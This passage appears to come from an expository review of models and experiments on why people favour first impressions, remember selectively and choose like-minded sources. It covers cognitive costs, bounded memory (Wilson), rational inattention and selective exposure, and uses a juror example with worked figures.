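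Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, studied fatigue together with accountability. Students who had just sat a long final exam showed more primacy in their impressions than students who weren't tired. The difference disappeared when the researchers held the students accountable for their impressions. Webster and colleagues suggest that fatigue makes processing "subjectively costly", which increases the desire to settle on an answer.

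They also consider a rival explanation, that tired people have less mental capacity. But accountability restored the students' performance, which shouldn't have happened if the exam had left them unable to process the later information. The result therefore favours a higher cognitive cost over a fixed loss of capacity. It doesn't rule out a partial loss that people can overcome by trying harder, which may be hard to distinguish from a higher cost in practice.

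People could also stick with first impressions because they want a settled answer, apart from any wish to save effort. Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, call this desire for definite knowledge on an issue the need for closure. They distinguish the urge to reach an answer quickly from the urge to keep it. The first might lead someone to stop reading early even if reading on took no effort, and the second might lead them to resist contrary evidence even if it took no effort to understand. Time pressure and fatigue could act by making reading harder or by strengthening the desire for closure, so these experiments don't measure the effect of cognitive cost alone.

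Smith's own experiments with ultimate frisbee players give less support to the cost explanation. Players watched film of someone catching and throwing, and those who saw the good performances first rated the person's ability more highly. Making the raters accountable didn't remove this primacy effect. In another experiment, Smith used a questionnaire to separate people who enjoy effortful thinking from those who don't. Ahlering and Parker had found in 1989 that only people who don't enjoy it showed primacy, as one would expect if thinking takes them more effort. Smith found the reverse when raters gave one judgment at the end. Those who enjoyed thinking rated the declining performance 1.11 points higher than the improving one on a ten-point scale, while the others showed a difference of 0.30, which was not statistically significant. With about 40 people in each group, Smith's result doesn't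 overturn Ahlering and Parker's, but it leaves the link between primacy and enjoyment of thinking unsettled.

Time pressure also may not have the same effect on every kind of early influence. Kruglanski and Freund expected it to strengthen numerical anchoring as well as primacy. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier report four studies with 898 people in which they could not confirm that giving people less time brings their estimates closer to an anchor. Time pressure could still increase primacy if it makes people skip evidence, which anchoring need not involve.

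### When later evidence counts for more

In many experiments, later evidence instead has more influence than earlier evidence. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn reviewed 76 experiments in 1992, and Smith reproduces their count. The results below are grouped by when people gave their judgments and how complex the evidence was.

| Task | Primacy | Recency | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment at the end, simple evidence | 31 | 7 | 3 |
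| One judgment at the end, complex evidence | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| A judgment after every item | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| All experiments | 36 | 35 | 5 |

A count like this doesn't account for the size and quality of the experiments, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. Primacy is common when people hear simple items and judge once, but rare when they have to judge after every item. In *Sequential effects in impression formation with binary intermittent responding* (1969), for example, 100 students said whether they liked or disliked a person after each of six traits, and the later traits had more influence.

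Complex evidence poses a more serious problem for the cost explanation. It should take more effort to process, so people should stop sooner and show more primacy, but recency was more common. The effect of length fits the explanation better. Among the experiments with one final judgment, 14 of the 18 with long series of evidence found primacy, compared with 20 of the 36 with short ones. A longer series gives people more time to reach their threshold for stopping and leaves more evidence after that point.

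Hogarth and Einhorn proposed a belief-adjustment model to explain these patterns. It needs neither a stopping threshold nor a processing cost. A person starts from an anchor, here meaning their current belief, and adjusts it in the light of new evidence:

new belief = old belief + weight × (value of the evidence − reference point)

Suppose a person reads the same file, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with a weight of 0.3 and their current belief as the reference point. If they start at 0.5 and adjust after every item, their belief rises to 0.83 after the three 1s, then falls to 0.28 after the three 0s. The last items have the most influence because each adjustment reduces the influence of everything before it.

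In the model, a person who waits until the end instead uses the first item as the anchor, so they start at 1. The other five items average 0.4, and the person adjusts once towards that average, to 1 + 0.3 × (0.4 − 1) = 0.82. The same file now leaves them strongly inclined towards 1. Reversing the file reverses both results, giving 0.72 for the person who adjusts each time and 0.18 for the person who waits.

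This explains why the timing of the judgment can matter so much. Kerstholt and Jackson found the same contrast in a 1998 study of criminal trials. As Smith describes it, people who judged the defendant's guilt after every witness statement showed recency, while those who judged once at the end showed primacy. A juror who updates their verdict after each witness may therefore favour the side that speaks last.

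Hogarth and Einhorn suggested that when evidence is complex, people adjust their judgment after each item even if they have to report only a final one, because holding all the items in mind until the end is too demanding. The cognitive-cost explanation can accommodate this, since keeping a running judgment saves effort. But then saving effort can produce recency as well as primacy. Predicting which will occur requires specifying whether it takes more effort to take in each new item or to remember the earlier ones.

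*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that recency also persisted after training designed to help people understand the task. In *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020), which used judgments of people's actual behaviour, overall impressions were more closely associated with impressions from later situations than with those from early ones. This finding does not fit well with the idea that people make up their minds early and then stop paying attention.

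### Early preferences that last

Other experiments let people choose what evidence they see. Chris Harris and colleagues published one in *Motivation Science* in 2024, described in *How first impressions can trap us into making suboptimal decisions* (Dolan, 2024). They first showed 100 people draws from two bags of coloured balls. One bag appeared more often but won on only 75% of draws, compared with 80% for the other. Participants then made 83 draws of their own, trying to earn as many points as possible. At first they strongly preferred the familiar bag, and this preference persisted.

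At those rates, this persistence loses few wins and is not very surprising. Someone who always chose the better bag would win, on average, only about four more times in 83 draws. Even after 40 draws from each bag, the better one would have produced more wins only about two times in three.

A second experiment with another 100 people lowered the familiar bag's winning rate to 67%. The better bag would now give about 11 more wins than the familiar one over the 83 draws, and after 40 draws from each, it would be ahead nearly nine times in ten. Participants eventually learned which bag was better, but Harris said it took them "a very long time".

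The cost that could explain participants' slowness is mostly the points they expect to lose by trying the less familiar bag instead of their favourite. Little of it is a processing cost, since drawing from either bag takes the same effort and participants see the result either way. Harris mentions this kind of loss, along with time, energy and money, as a good reason to settle quickly on an option.

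The cost of exploring can help explain why people kept a mistaken preference for the familiar bag, but neither kind of cost explains how they formed it. The familiar bag had appeared more often but won less often, and participants had already seen the draws that showed this. A person who updated correctly on those draws would usually have started out preferring the other bag, particularly in the second experiment.

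## Limited memory

A processing cost gives a juror a reason to stop reading. But even a juror who gladly reads all forty documents may finish with only a rough impression of them, because she can't keep every detail in mind. Halpern and colleagues treat processing costs and limited memory as separate limits with separate histories in game theory. In Ariel Rubinstein's approach, people bear a cost for computation, while in Abraham Neyman's they can compute at no cost up to a fixed limit. Such a limit can also produce first-impression bias, confirmation bias and belief polarization, but in this case people take in the late evidence and fail to store it.

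### Wilson's model

In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, Wilson (2003) studied a person with a fixed number of memory states, *N*. The paper first circulated in 2002, and the final version appeared in *Econometrica* in 2014. The problem goes back to *Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970), which worked out how well a system with finite memory can decide between two hypotheses.

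The juror plays the guessing game again, with signals that are right with probability ρ, but reading them costs nothing and she doesn't choose when to stop. Before each signal, the process ends with a small probability η, and she must then give her verdict. She can choose any rule for moving between memory states, including a random one, but the rule can depend only on her present state and the new signal, so she can't count the signals or tell how long she has been reading.

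A juror with perfect memory would need to remember only the lead, but the lead can grow without limit, so five memory states can't hold every possible lead. If ρ is 0.7 and the process is likely to be very long, then under the best rule, the five states have these meanings.

| Memory state | As if she remembered | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 signals for innocence | 3.3% |
| 2 | 3 for innocence, 1 for guilt | 15.5% |
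| 3 | 2 for each | 50% |
| 4 | 1 for innocence, 3 for guilt | 84.5% |
| 5 | 4 signals for guilt | 96.7% |

She starts in state 3 and moves up one state after a signal of guilt and down one after a signal of innocence. She never skips a state, because skipping would let her reach an end state on less evidence, making the end states less informative.

### Why she rarely leaves the end states

In state 5, another signal for guilt can't move her any higher. The difficult choice is how often to step back towards the middle after a signal for innocence, and the long-run accuracy of her verdict depends on it.

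| Chance of leaving an end state after a contrary signal | Long-run accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 88.2% |
| 10% | 95.4% |
| 1% | 96.6% |
| Never | 84.5% |

If she always steps back, she spends about 40% of her time in the three middle states, where her verdict is less reliable. If she never does, her verdict is fixed once either side leads by two signals, and she does no better than a reader who stops at that point to save effort.

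Leaving rarely keeps her out of the middle but still lets her correct a mistake. Once she steps back from the wrong end, she has a 59% chance of reaching the right end before she returns. If she steps back from the right end, her chance of crossing to the wrong one is only about 5%. Over a long enough period, she therefore spends nearly all her time at the right end. Wilson's general formula for the limit of this accuracy is

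1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ)^(*N* − 1))

which is 96.7% for five states. If she never left the end states, the exponent would be half as large.

The best probability of leaving an extreme memory state depends on how many signals the decision-maker expects to receive. Leaving more often wastes time in the middle states, while leaving less often makes it more likely that the process ends before she has corrected a wrong start. The formulas in Wilson's *Supplement to "Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing"* (2014) imply that the best probability shrinks with the square root of η, the chance that the process ends after each signal. In the five-state example, it is close to √(2η), or about 10% if she expects 200 signals and 1% if she expects 20,000.

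A sensible person can read a contrary signal and then act as if she hadn't, because she may have no memory state for the belief it implies. In state 5, for example, she is 96.7% sure of guilt, and a signal for innocence should lower this to 92.7%. She has to store either 96.7% or 84.5%, and the correct value is exactly halfway between them in log odds. Wilson also proves that she never has an incentive to break the best rule partway through.

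### Ignoring weak signals

With more than two kinds of signal, the best rule for a long process uses only the strongest signal on each side. Suppose the juror sees four kinds of document, which turn up with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 if the defendant is guilty, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 if he is innocent. If she moves up after either of the first two kinds and down after either of the others, each move rests on a signal that is right 70% of the time, and her long-run accuracy is 96.7%. If she moves only after the first and last kinds, each move rests on odds of 4 to 1, and her accuracy rises to 256/257, or 99.6%. Ignoring half the documents helps because she has so few states that each move should represent as much evidence as possible.

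This advice would be bad for someone who expects to decide tomorrow. Hu (2022) points out in *Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers* that Wilson's results hold in the limit where the decision is very far off compared with the size of the memory. Hu obtains results for any value of η when one kind of signal is almost conclusive. After that signal, the best rule can be to jump straight to an end state and never leave it, even though later signals are still informative. A juror who follows this rule may keep the wrong verdict however much contrary evidence she reads.

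### Two jurors who start one state apart

Suppose two jurors both use the five-state rule. Because of what they read earlier, the first is in state 2 and the second in state 3. They now read the same four documents, one for innocence followed by three for guilt.

| Document | First juror's state | Second juror's state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 |
| For innocence | 1 | 2 |
| For guilt | 1 | 3 |
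| For guilt | 1 | 4 |
| For guilt | 1 | 5 |

The first document takes the first juror to an end state. If her chance of leaving that state after each contrary signal is 1%, she has a 97% chance of ignoring all three documents for guilt. The second juror is still in the middle of the scale when those three documents arrive, so each one moves her towards guilt. The first juror's probability of guilt falls from 15.5% to 3.3%, while the second's rises from 50% to 96.7%. This is belief polarization in the strict sense. Bayes' rule would have moved both towards guilt, the first to 50% and the second to 84.5%.

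Halpern and colleagues describe a similar pair but accidentally swap the final decisions. The person stuck at one end should choose the hypothesis that end represents, as the first juror does here by voting to acquit.

In Wilson's five-state example, two people start in states 2 and 4 and see two reports on each side. In two of the six possible orders, both people move outwards to opposite ends. In the other four, one moves outwards and the other finishes where they began. The reports are balanced, so none of these orders should change anyone's mind. Two people can move apart like this with any number of states above three, provided they start in different states and neither starts at an end. This becomes very unlikely as memory grows, because someone with many states needs a long run of evidence to reach an end.

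### First impressions, last impressions and confidence

Over a short series, the order of the evidence affects this juror much as it affects a reader with cognitive costs. If she starts in the middle and reads three documents for guilt followed by three for innocence, the first two take her to state 5, and she will probably still be there at the end. Wilson shows that over a long series, the latest signals have more influence than the earliest. If the juror has a 1% chance of leaving an extreme state after a contrary signal, the effect of her first impression halves about every 160 signals, while a run of signals at the end still has its full effect on her verdict. A reader with cognitive costs who has stopped reading never shows this recency effect.

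Experiments on the order of evidence can't easily refute Wilson's model, and they give it little support. In Hogarth and Einhorn's review, long series with a single final judgment mostly produced primacy, which seems to conflict with the model. But what counts as long in the model depends on how rarely the person leaves an end state, which an experimenter can't observe directly.

In the simple cost model, a reader who updates correctly is calibrated whenever she stops. The juror with five memory states is calibrated only on average over a long process. Two signals for guilt take her from state 3 to state 5, where she is 96.7% sure, but jurors who have seen only two agreeing signals are right 84.5% of the time. She is too confident because moving up one state changes her odds as much as two signals should. If signals for guilt outnumber signals for innocence by more than four after a long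 series, she is not confident enough, because she should be more than 96.7% sure but has no state for it. The simple cost model predicts neither error, but Wilson connects them to experiments in which people were too confident after a little weak evidence and not confident enough after a lot of strong evidence.

### When the world changes

Halpern, Pass and Seeman's *I'm Doing as Well as I Can* (2012) studies limited memory in a world that changes, whereas Wilson's defendant is either guilty or innocent throughout. In a changing world, an investor may learn that the market is good just before it turns bad. The paper uses finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of states as signals arrive.

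In each round the investor chooses a safe action, which pays 0, or a risky one. In Halpern and colleagues' numerical example, the risky action pays 1 in good times and −1 in bad times, and times switch between good and bad with probability 0.001 per round. Only the risky action produces a signal, which is one of four kinds, with the same probabilities as the juror's documents. Under the simple rule they propose, the investor plays safe in the bottom state but occasionally tries the risky action. In every other state she takes the risky action, moving up after the strongest good signal and down after the strongest bad one.

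Times are good half the time, so even an investor who learned of every change immediately could average only 0.5 per round. In simulations, an automaton with five states earned more than 0.4 and one with two states more than 0.15, while choosing at random earns 0. Halpern and colleagues also prove that the rule's average earnings approach 0.5 as the number of states grows, provided changes become rare quickly enough. They report that the rule behaves qualitatively like people in experiments with safe and risky choices, who explore occasionally, often repeat their last action, and respond mainly to surprising results.

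They did not find the best automaton, but they argue that it should not have sticky end states, because the investor has to react fairly quickly when good times end. This holds only if changes are frequent enough. Monte and Said (2013), in *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World*, solved a simpler problem in which a signal arrives every round whatever the person does. They considered rules that treat the two sides alike and never move against a signal. For three states and signals that are right 70% of the time, their results give the following ranges.

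| Chance of change per round | Best rule with three memory states |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Leave an end state only sometimes after a contrary signal |
| 8.7% to 14.8% | Move one state after every contrary signal |
| Above 14.8% | Follow the latest signal and ignore the middle state |

When the world has a 0.1% chance of changing, the best probability of leaving an end state after a contrary signal is about 10%, so sticky end states can still be optimal if the world changes slowly. Once the chance of change reaches 21%, even a person with perfect memory can do no better than follow the latest signal, so extra memory doesn't help.

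In *Bounded memory in a changing world*, Chatterjee, Guryev and Hu (2022) also find that the best rule depends on the signals. When signals have similar strengths, it can be a recency bias. When one signal is very informative, the best rule ignores the possibility that the world will change.

### Throwing signals back

*Selective Sampling with Information-Storage Constraints* (Jehiel and Steiner, 2018) limits memory even more severely. In its simplest model, a person can remember only one signal. After seeing it, she can either act on it or forget it and draw another. Drawing again takes no time or effort, and she can do it as often as she likes.

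Suppose a juror starts out 70% sure of guilt, and each signal is right 70% of the time. If she acts on the first signal, she is right 70% of the time, no better than if she ignored the evidence and voted to convict. According to Jehiel and Steiner's formulas, she should instead always accept a signal for guilt, but discard a signal for innocence about 69% of the time and draw another. This raises her accuracy to 74.4%.

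The method works because the rejected signals still affect which signal she finally accepts. If the defendant is guilty, a new draw will probably favour guilt, and she will accept it. If he is innocent, signals for innocence keep coming until she accepts one. An accepted signal for innocence has therefore often followed others that she rejected. It makes innocence 60% likely, whereas the first signal alone would have made it 50% likely.

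This is confirmation bias in memory, since she keeps every signal that agrees with her and forgets most that don't. She votes to convict 58% of innocent defendants, compared with 30% if she had acted on the first signal. She still does better overall because she also votes to convict 88% of the guilty instead of 70%, and she had good reason to think guilt more likely.

Jehiel and Steiner's juror allows for her own forgetting when she judges what a remembered signal means. People may not do this. *Selective Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2023) models people who remember some experiences more readily than others but update as if the experiences they remember were the only ones that had occurred. Selective memory of that kind is a mistake, so an experiment that finds selective recall doesn't show that the recall is optimal.

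The model also predicts that slower decisions are less accurate. A juror who accepts her first signal is right 78% of the time, while one who accepts her fourth is right only 52% of the time. Long hesitation suggests that the defendant is innocent, and she judges innocent defendants poorly. Jehiel and Steiner cite an experiment by Ratcliff and McKoon in which people judged patterns of moving dots after learning which answer was more likely. Late answers were less accurate, as the model predicts. This result counts against the simplest version of Wald's test, in which slow decisions are as accurate as quick ones.

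### Telling a full memory from a costly page

A juror with limited memory can describe the last document if someone asks her straight away, though it may not have changed her verdict, whereas a juror who stopped reading can't say what it contained. Asch's subject who noticed the word "evasive" but left it out of the impression fits limited memory better. Shorter or clearer documents should help the juror who stopped reading, while keeping notes should help the one with limited memory.

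Higher stakes should affect a juror who finds it an effort to read evidence differently from one with limited memory. Doubling the prize for a right verdict makes the first juror demand more evidence. In Wilson's model and in Jehiel and Steiner's, doubling the value of both a correct conviction and a correct acquittal changes nothing, because the juror already uses her limited memory as well as she can. Only the relative size of the two values matters.

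This contrast disappears if people can extend their memory through effort, for example by concentrating harder. Halpern and colleagues note that subtracting a suitable amount from the payoff for each state would lead a person to choose an automaton of a particular size. A sixth state would raise the juror's long-run accuracy from 96.7% to 98.6%. If each state reduces the payoff by 0.02, the extra state isn't worth having when the prize is 1, but it is when the prize is 2. The experiments in which accountability weakened primacy are therefore evidence against a strictly fixed memory, but not against one that people can extend with effort.

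## Confirmation bias in the choice of evidence

So far the jurors have taken documents as they came and decided only when to stop reading or what to remember. Outside a jury room, people can usually also choose whom to listen to, and they often choose someone who already agrees with them, which looks like confirmation bias. *The Value of Biased Information* (Calvert, 1985) shows that a person who wants only to decide well may make the same choice, even when like-minded advice is no easier or more pleasant to hear.

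### Two advisers

Suppose a juror is 70% sure that a defendant is guilty and can consult one of two colleagues who have studied the file. One is a former prosecutor, who recommends convicting every guilty defendant but also 30% of innocent ones. The other is a former defence lawyer, who recommends acquitting every innocent defendant but also 30% of guilty ones.

If she follows the prosecutor, she makes a mistake only when the defendant is innocent and the prosecutor recommends conviction. This has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so she is right 91% of the time. If she follows the defence lawyer, her chance of a mistake is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so she is right 79% of the time. If she follows a neutral adviser who is wrong about 15% of guilty defendants and 15% of innocent ones, she is right 85% of the time. She does best with the prosecutor because the prosecutor is wrong only about innocent defendants,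 and she thinks this defendant is probably guilty.

If she starts out 80% sure of guilt, the defence lawyer is no use to her. A recommendation to acquit would leave her 55% sure of guilt, so she would still vote to convict.

The prosecutor's advice is useful because a rare recommendation to acquit proves innocence. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies this reasoning to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a danger. The juror who is 70% sure of guilt has a 79% chance of hearing a recommendation to convict, which makes her 88.6% sure, and a 21% chance of learning that the defendant is innocent. An observer would usually see her belief in guilt confirmed, even though these outcomes average out to the 70% she started with, as they must for anyone who updates correctly.

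Once the prosecutor has recommended conviction, consulting the defence lawyer as well isn't worth any effort, because even a recommendation to acquit would only bring her back to 70%, and she would still convict. If she had started with the defence lawyer, however, consulting the prosecutor as well would have raised her accuracy from 79% to 91%.

### Where an adviser draws the line

Advisers often reduce detailed evidence to a recommendation. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, showed that this loss of detail can make like-minded advisers more useful. Someone who strongly favours one option needs strong evidence to change course, so an adviser who recommends the alternative on weak evidence is less helpful than a like-minded one, who recommends it only when the evidence is strong.

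Wilson's model has four kinds of document, which turn up with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 if the defendant is guilty, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 if he is innocent. In an example with these documents, an adviser reads one and recommends a verdict to the juror who is 70% sure of guilt.

| Adviser recommends acquittal after | Juror's probability of guilt if she hears "acquit" | Chance of a right verdict |
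|---|---|---|
| The fourth kind only | 37% | 75% |
| The third or fourth kind | 50% | 70% |
| Any but the first kind | 61% | 70% |

Only the adviser who is hardest to persuade of innocence improves her verdict. She would do no better by reading the document herself, because only the fourth kind of document should change her mind. This adviser saves her the effort of reading without leaving out anything that matters to her decision.

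A second juror, who is only 30% sure of guilt, should choose the opposite adviser, who recommends conviction only after the first kind of document. The two advisers disagree when the document is of the second or third kind, which happens half the time. The first juror then hears "convict" and goes from 70% to 78%, while the second hears "acquit" and goes from 30% to 22%. If both had read a document of the second kind themselves, both would have thought guilt more likely than before.

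Suen also found that relying on like-minded advisers slows learning, and that the resulting bias can become permanent if information is costly. Suppose the first juror's adviser recommends conviction after each of two separate documents. She is now 84% sure of guilt, and one recommendation to acquit would no longer change her vote. Only a longer run of advice could change it, so if each consultation costs enough, she should stop consulting the adviser. This adviser recommends conviction twice in a row for 36% of innocent defendants.

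### Paying for a fall in uncertainty

The juror had to choose between ready-made advisers, but in models of rational inattention people design their own signal. They choose how likely each possible finding is under each hypothesis, for example by deciding which questions to ask and how thoroughly to check the answers. In the standard version, the signal's cost is proportional to how much it is expected to reduce the entropy of their beliefs.

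Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If *p* is the juror's probability of guilt, her entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Her entropy is 1 bit at 50%, 0.88 bits at 70%, 0.47 bits at 90% and zero at certainty. A signal that takes her from 50% to either 90% or 10% therefore reduces her entropy by 0.53 bits. A surprising finding can increase her entropy, so the cost depends on the average reduction over all possible findings.

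Suppose a right verdict is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each bit of information costs *κ*. A slightly more accurate signal is worth its extra cost until the odds of either guilt or innocence reach 2^(1/*κ*) to 1. If a bit costs 1/3, those odds are 8 to 1, so the best signal leaves the juror believing the probability of guilt is either 88.9% or 11.1%. This is true for any starting belief between those two values.

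| Starting probability of guilt | Chance that the signal favours guilt | Expected fall in entropy | Payoff after costs | Payoff without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 bits | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 76% | 0.38 bits | 0.763 | 0.700 |
| 85% | 95% | 0.11 bits | 0.853 | 0.850 |
| 90% | – | None | 0.900 | 0.900 |

When she starts out 70% sure that the defendant is guilty, she designs a signal that leans towards guilt, as the former prosecutor does. It points to guilt for 96% of guilty defendants and 28% of innocent ones. If she started at 50%, her signal would be wrong about 11% of guilty defendants and 11% of innocent ones.

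### Identical people who end up opposed

Nimark and Sundaresan (2019), in *Inattention and belief polarization*, studied people who choose signals in this way over time. They call the tendency to choose signals that are likely to reinforce one's beliefs the confirmation effect. They also found a complacency effect, in which people choose less informative signals as they become surer. Someone who is sure enough chooses a signal with no information. People may then stop updating their beliefs and disagree permanently, as noted in the 2018 version of the paper.

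The guessing game with entropy costs gives a simple example of how this could happen. Suppose many jurors start out 50% sure of guilt, each bit of information costs them 1/3, and the defendant is innocent. They all choose the same kind of signal, but each draws a separate finding. Eight in nine become 88.9% sure of innocence, one in nine becomes 88.9% sure of guilt, and neither group has a reason to learn more. If a bit cost 1/2 instead, the jurors would stop at 80%, and one in five would wrongly favor guilt.

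These jurors had the same starting beliefs, costs and goals, and they are all calibrated. Chance alone put them in different groups, and the cost of learning keeps them there. But they don't meet the strict definition of belief polarization, because each saw a different finding.

The strength of the complacency effect depends on how the cost of a signal is measured. Nimark and Sundaresan found that the effect holds throughout if cost is proportional to channel capacity, but not if it is proportional to the fall in entropy. Channel capacity is the largest expected fall in entropy that a signal could produce under any prior belief. For a signal that is right 90% of the time, it is 0.53 bits. Someone who is already 95% sure can expect this signal to reduce their entropy by only 0.12 bits, so under the entropy measure it costs them less than a quarter as much as it costs someone who starts at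 50%. This lower cost encourages people who are nearly certain of their belief to keep learning. Capacity seems closer to a processing cost, since a report takes about as long to read whatever the reader already believes.

People's beliefs can also diverge because they need to know different things. *The Status Quo and Belief Polarization of Inattentive Agents* (Novák, Matveenko and Ravaioli, 2024) showed that rationally inattentive people with the same initial beliefs can become polarized if they value the status quo differently. For example, suppose a new policy is equally likely to be worth 0, 5 or 10, and its true value is 5. Someone whose present situation is worth 4 needs to find out only whether the policy is worth more than that. When they learn that it is, they raise their estimate from 5 to 7.5. Someone whose present situation is worth 6 learns that the policy is worth less and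 lowers their estimate to 2.5. Both now know which option is better for them, but their estimates of the policy have moved away from the truth in opposite directions. A laboratory experiment in the same paper confirmed its predictions about how people choose information and how their beliefs polarize.

### When the other side's source is better

A juror who can consult only one adviser should choose the like-minded one. If she can ask for advice more than once, the best choice may change. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2019) found that people who are fairly sure should choose a source that leans towards their belief, while people who are less sure should choose one that leans against it.

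The sources in Che and Mierendorff's model resemble the two advisers. A source that leans towards guilt usually provides weak support for guilt but occasionally turns up conclusive evidence of innocence. Choosing that source is therefore a way to look for such evidence. Che and Mierendorff compare this to a mathematician who believes a proof is correct and searches it for errors. A person who consults a like-minded source may be looking for a reason to change their mind, even though they will usually come away more confident in their view.

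In one of their examples, a juror earns 1 for a right choice, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.125 for each consultation. A source proves the truth 85% of the time when the truth is the opposite of what the source leans towards. A juror who can consult sources at most twice should act as follows.

| Probability of guilt | Best first step |
|---|---|
| Below 7% or above 93% | Vote at once |
| 7% to 27%, or 73% to 93% | Consult the source that leans her way, then vote |
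| 27% to 73% | Consult the source that leans the other way |

When she thinks guilt is 70% likely, consulting the source that leans towards guilt makes her right 95.5% of the time, and her payoff after costs is 0.785. If she starts with the source that leans towards innocence, she has a 59.5% chance of getting proof of guilt and voting immediately. Otherwise, her estimate of the probability of guilt falls to 26%, and she consults the same source again. This takes 1.4 consultations on average and makes her right 98.4% of the time, and her payoff is slightly higher, at 0.793. When she thinks guilt is 80% likely, the extra accuracy no longer justifies the extra consultations.

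Che and Mierendorff also solved a version in which people can keep learning as long as they like. When the cost of learning is very high, people should act at once. When it is moderate, those who learn should use only sources that lean toward what they already believe. Sources that lean the other way are worthwhile only when the cost is low and a person's beliefs are in the middle. People in the middle then keep looking until they find proof, so they take longer than people who started out surer, but they are more often right. Under the standard rational inattention model, by contrast, everyone who learns is equally accurate.

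Che and Mierendorff apply this to voters. They predict that strong partisans will read media that lean their way and become more partisan, producing an echo chamber. If the media are informative enough, moderates will read media that lean the other way and become less sure of their initial view. The cost explanation therefore doesn't predict that everyone will prefer to hear from their own side.

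### Choosing slanted sources at no cost

Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2021), in *How do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, tested whether people can tell when a like-minded source is better. Participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of 20 orange and green balls. They knew how many balls were each colour, and one colour always made up 14 to 16 of the 20. Before guessing, they chose one of two computerized advisers, knowing exactly how often each would give each kind of advice. Both advisers were free, and a right guess in a randomly chosen round earned $10.

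In half of the twelve main choices, the advisers could give false advice, like the former prosecutor and the former defence lawyer. In the other half, they never gave false advice but sometimes gave none. One adviser revealed the ball's colour 70% of the time when it was orange and 30% of the time when it was green, and the other did the reverse. A newspaper might be biased in the same way if it printed only true stories but left out many that embarrass the party it supports.

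If advisers are biased in what they stay silent about, it is better to choose the one biased against one's current belief. Someone who is 70% sure the ball is orange will guess orange without advice, so they most need to find out if it is green. With the adviser that usually reveals green balls, they make a mistake only if the ball is green and the adviser stays silent, which has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

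| How the advisers lean | Accuracy with the adviser that leans towards orange | Accuracy with the adviser that leans towards green |
|---|---|---|
| By giving false advice | 91% | 79% |
| By staying silent | 79% | 91% |

Always choosing the like-minded adviser therefore gains an expected $1.20 in one situation and loses $1.20 in the other. Charness and colleagues' 344 participants chose the better adviser 64% of the time when advisers could give false advice, but only 52% of the time when they could stay silent. Participants understood the task well enough to choose correctly 89% of the time in a control problem, where both advisers leaned the same way and one was plainly more informative.

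Allowing for up to two exceptions per person, 70% of participants consistently followed one of four rules. Of these, 35% chose the better adviser in both situations, 35% always chose the like-minded one, 17% always chose the one that leaned the other way, and 13% chose the one most likely to reveal the colour for certain. Those who always chose the like-minded adviser were right in the false-advice problems, but apparently for the wrong reason. If a person reads a like-minded newspaper, we can therefore infer little about how well they choose unless we also know how the newspaper leans.

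Processing costs don't explain these mistakes, because participants got one piece of advice whichever adviser they chose. An inability to use the better advisers' advice doesn't explain them either. In half the sessions, Charness and colleagues also had participants guess with each adviser in turn. They estimated that participants who always chose the like-minded adviser achieved 41% of the possible improvement in their guesses, and would have achieved 77% with the better advisers.

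A desire for a particular answer is also unlikely to explain these choices, since participants had no stake in the colour of a ball and the likelier colour kept changing. When Charness and colleagues asked participants to write advice for others, many who had chosen like-minded advisers defended the rule, arguing that one should pick the adviser who is most accurate about the likelier colour. This overlooks that one would guess that colour anyway. Participants who solved the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, were more likely to choose the better adviser throughout. The mistakes may therefore come from the difficulty of working out which source is better, an effort that the models above leave out.

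### Selective exposure

Psychologists have much more evidence on what they call selective exposure. In a typical experiment, people state an opinion or make a decision, then choose articles from a list of titles, half of which support that opinion or decision. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of such studies and found that people preferred supporting information by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. According to *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, this average comes from 91 studies and is equivalent to choosing 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one.

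Few of these studies can show whether the preference helped or harmed people's decisions, because opinions on topics such as abortion have no agreed right answer that an experimenter could reward. But Hart and colleagues found that people preferred opposing information when it would help them with a current goal. In a 1964 experiment by Canon, confident participants preferred opposing articles by 0.55 standard deviations if they expected to take part in a debate, but preferred supporting articles by 0.32 standard deviations if they expected to write an essay defending their view.

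Other results fit the models less well. The bias was weaker among people more confident in their views, whereas Che and Mierendorff's model predicts that fairly confident people will favour like-minded sources and moderates won't. The comparison is imperfect because some of the studies measured confidence through anxiety or feedback about a person's general ability to judge. Very confident people might also have no reason to prefer either side's articles, since neither would change their minds.

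The order of reading raises a similar problem. In a 1981 experiment by Frey, people who had just read an article against their decision then preferred supporting articles, while those who had just read a supporting one did not. Contrary evidence should make people less sure, which in Che and Mierendorff's model would tend to make the other side's source more attractive. Hart and colleagues explain the pattern Frey found by a motive to defend one's views, which is stronger after a challenge.

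A few of the studies varied the cost of information or how much of it people could have. In another of Frey's 1981 experiments, information was either free or had a price. The price made little difference in two of the four pairs of conditions. In the other two, people preferred supporting information by more than 0.6 standard deviations when it had a price, and slightly preferred opposing information when it was free. This partly supports the cost explanation, since a price gives people a reason not to get information from both sides.

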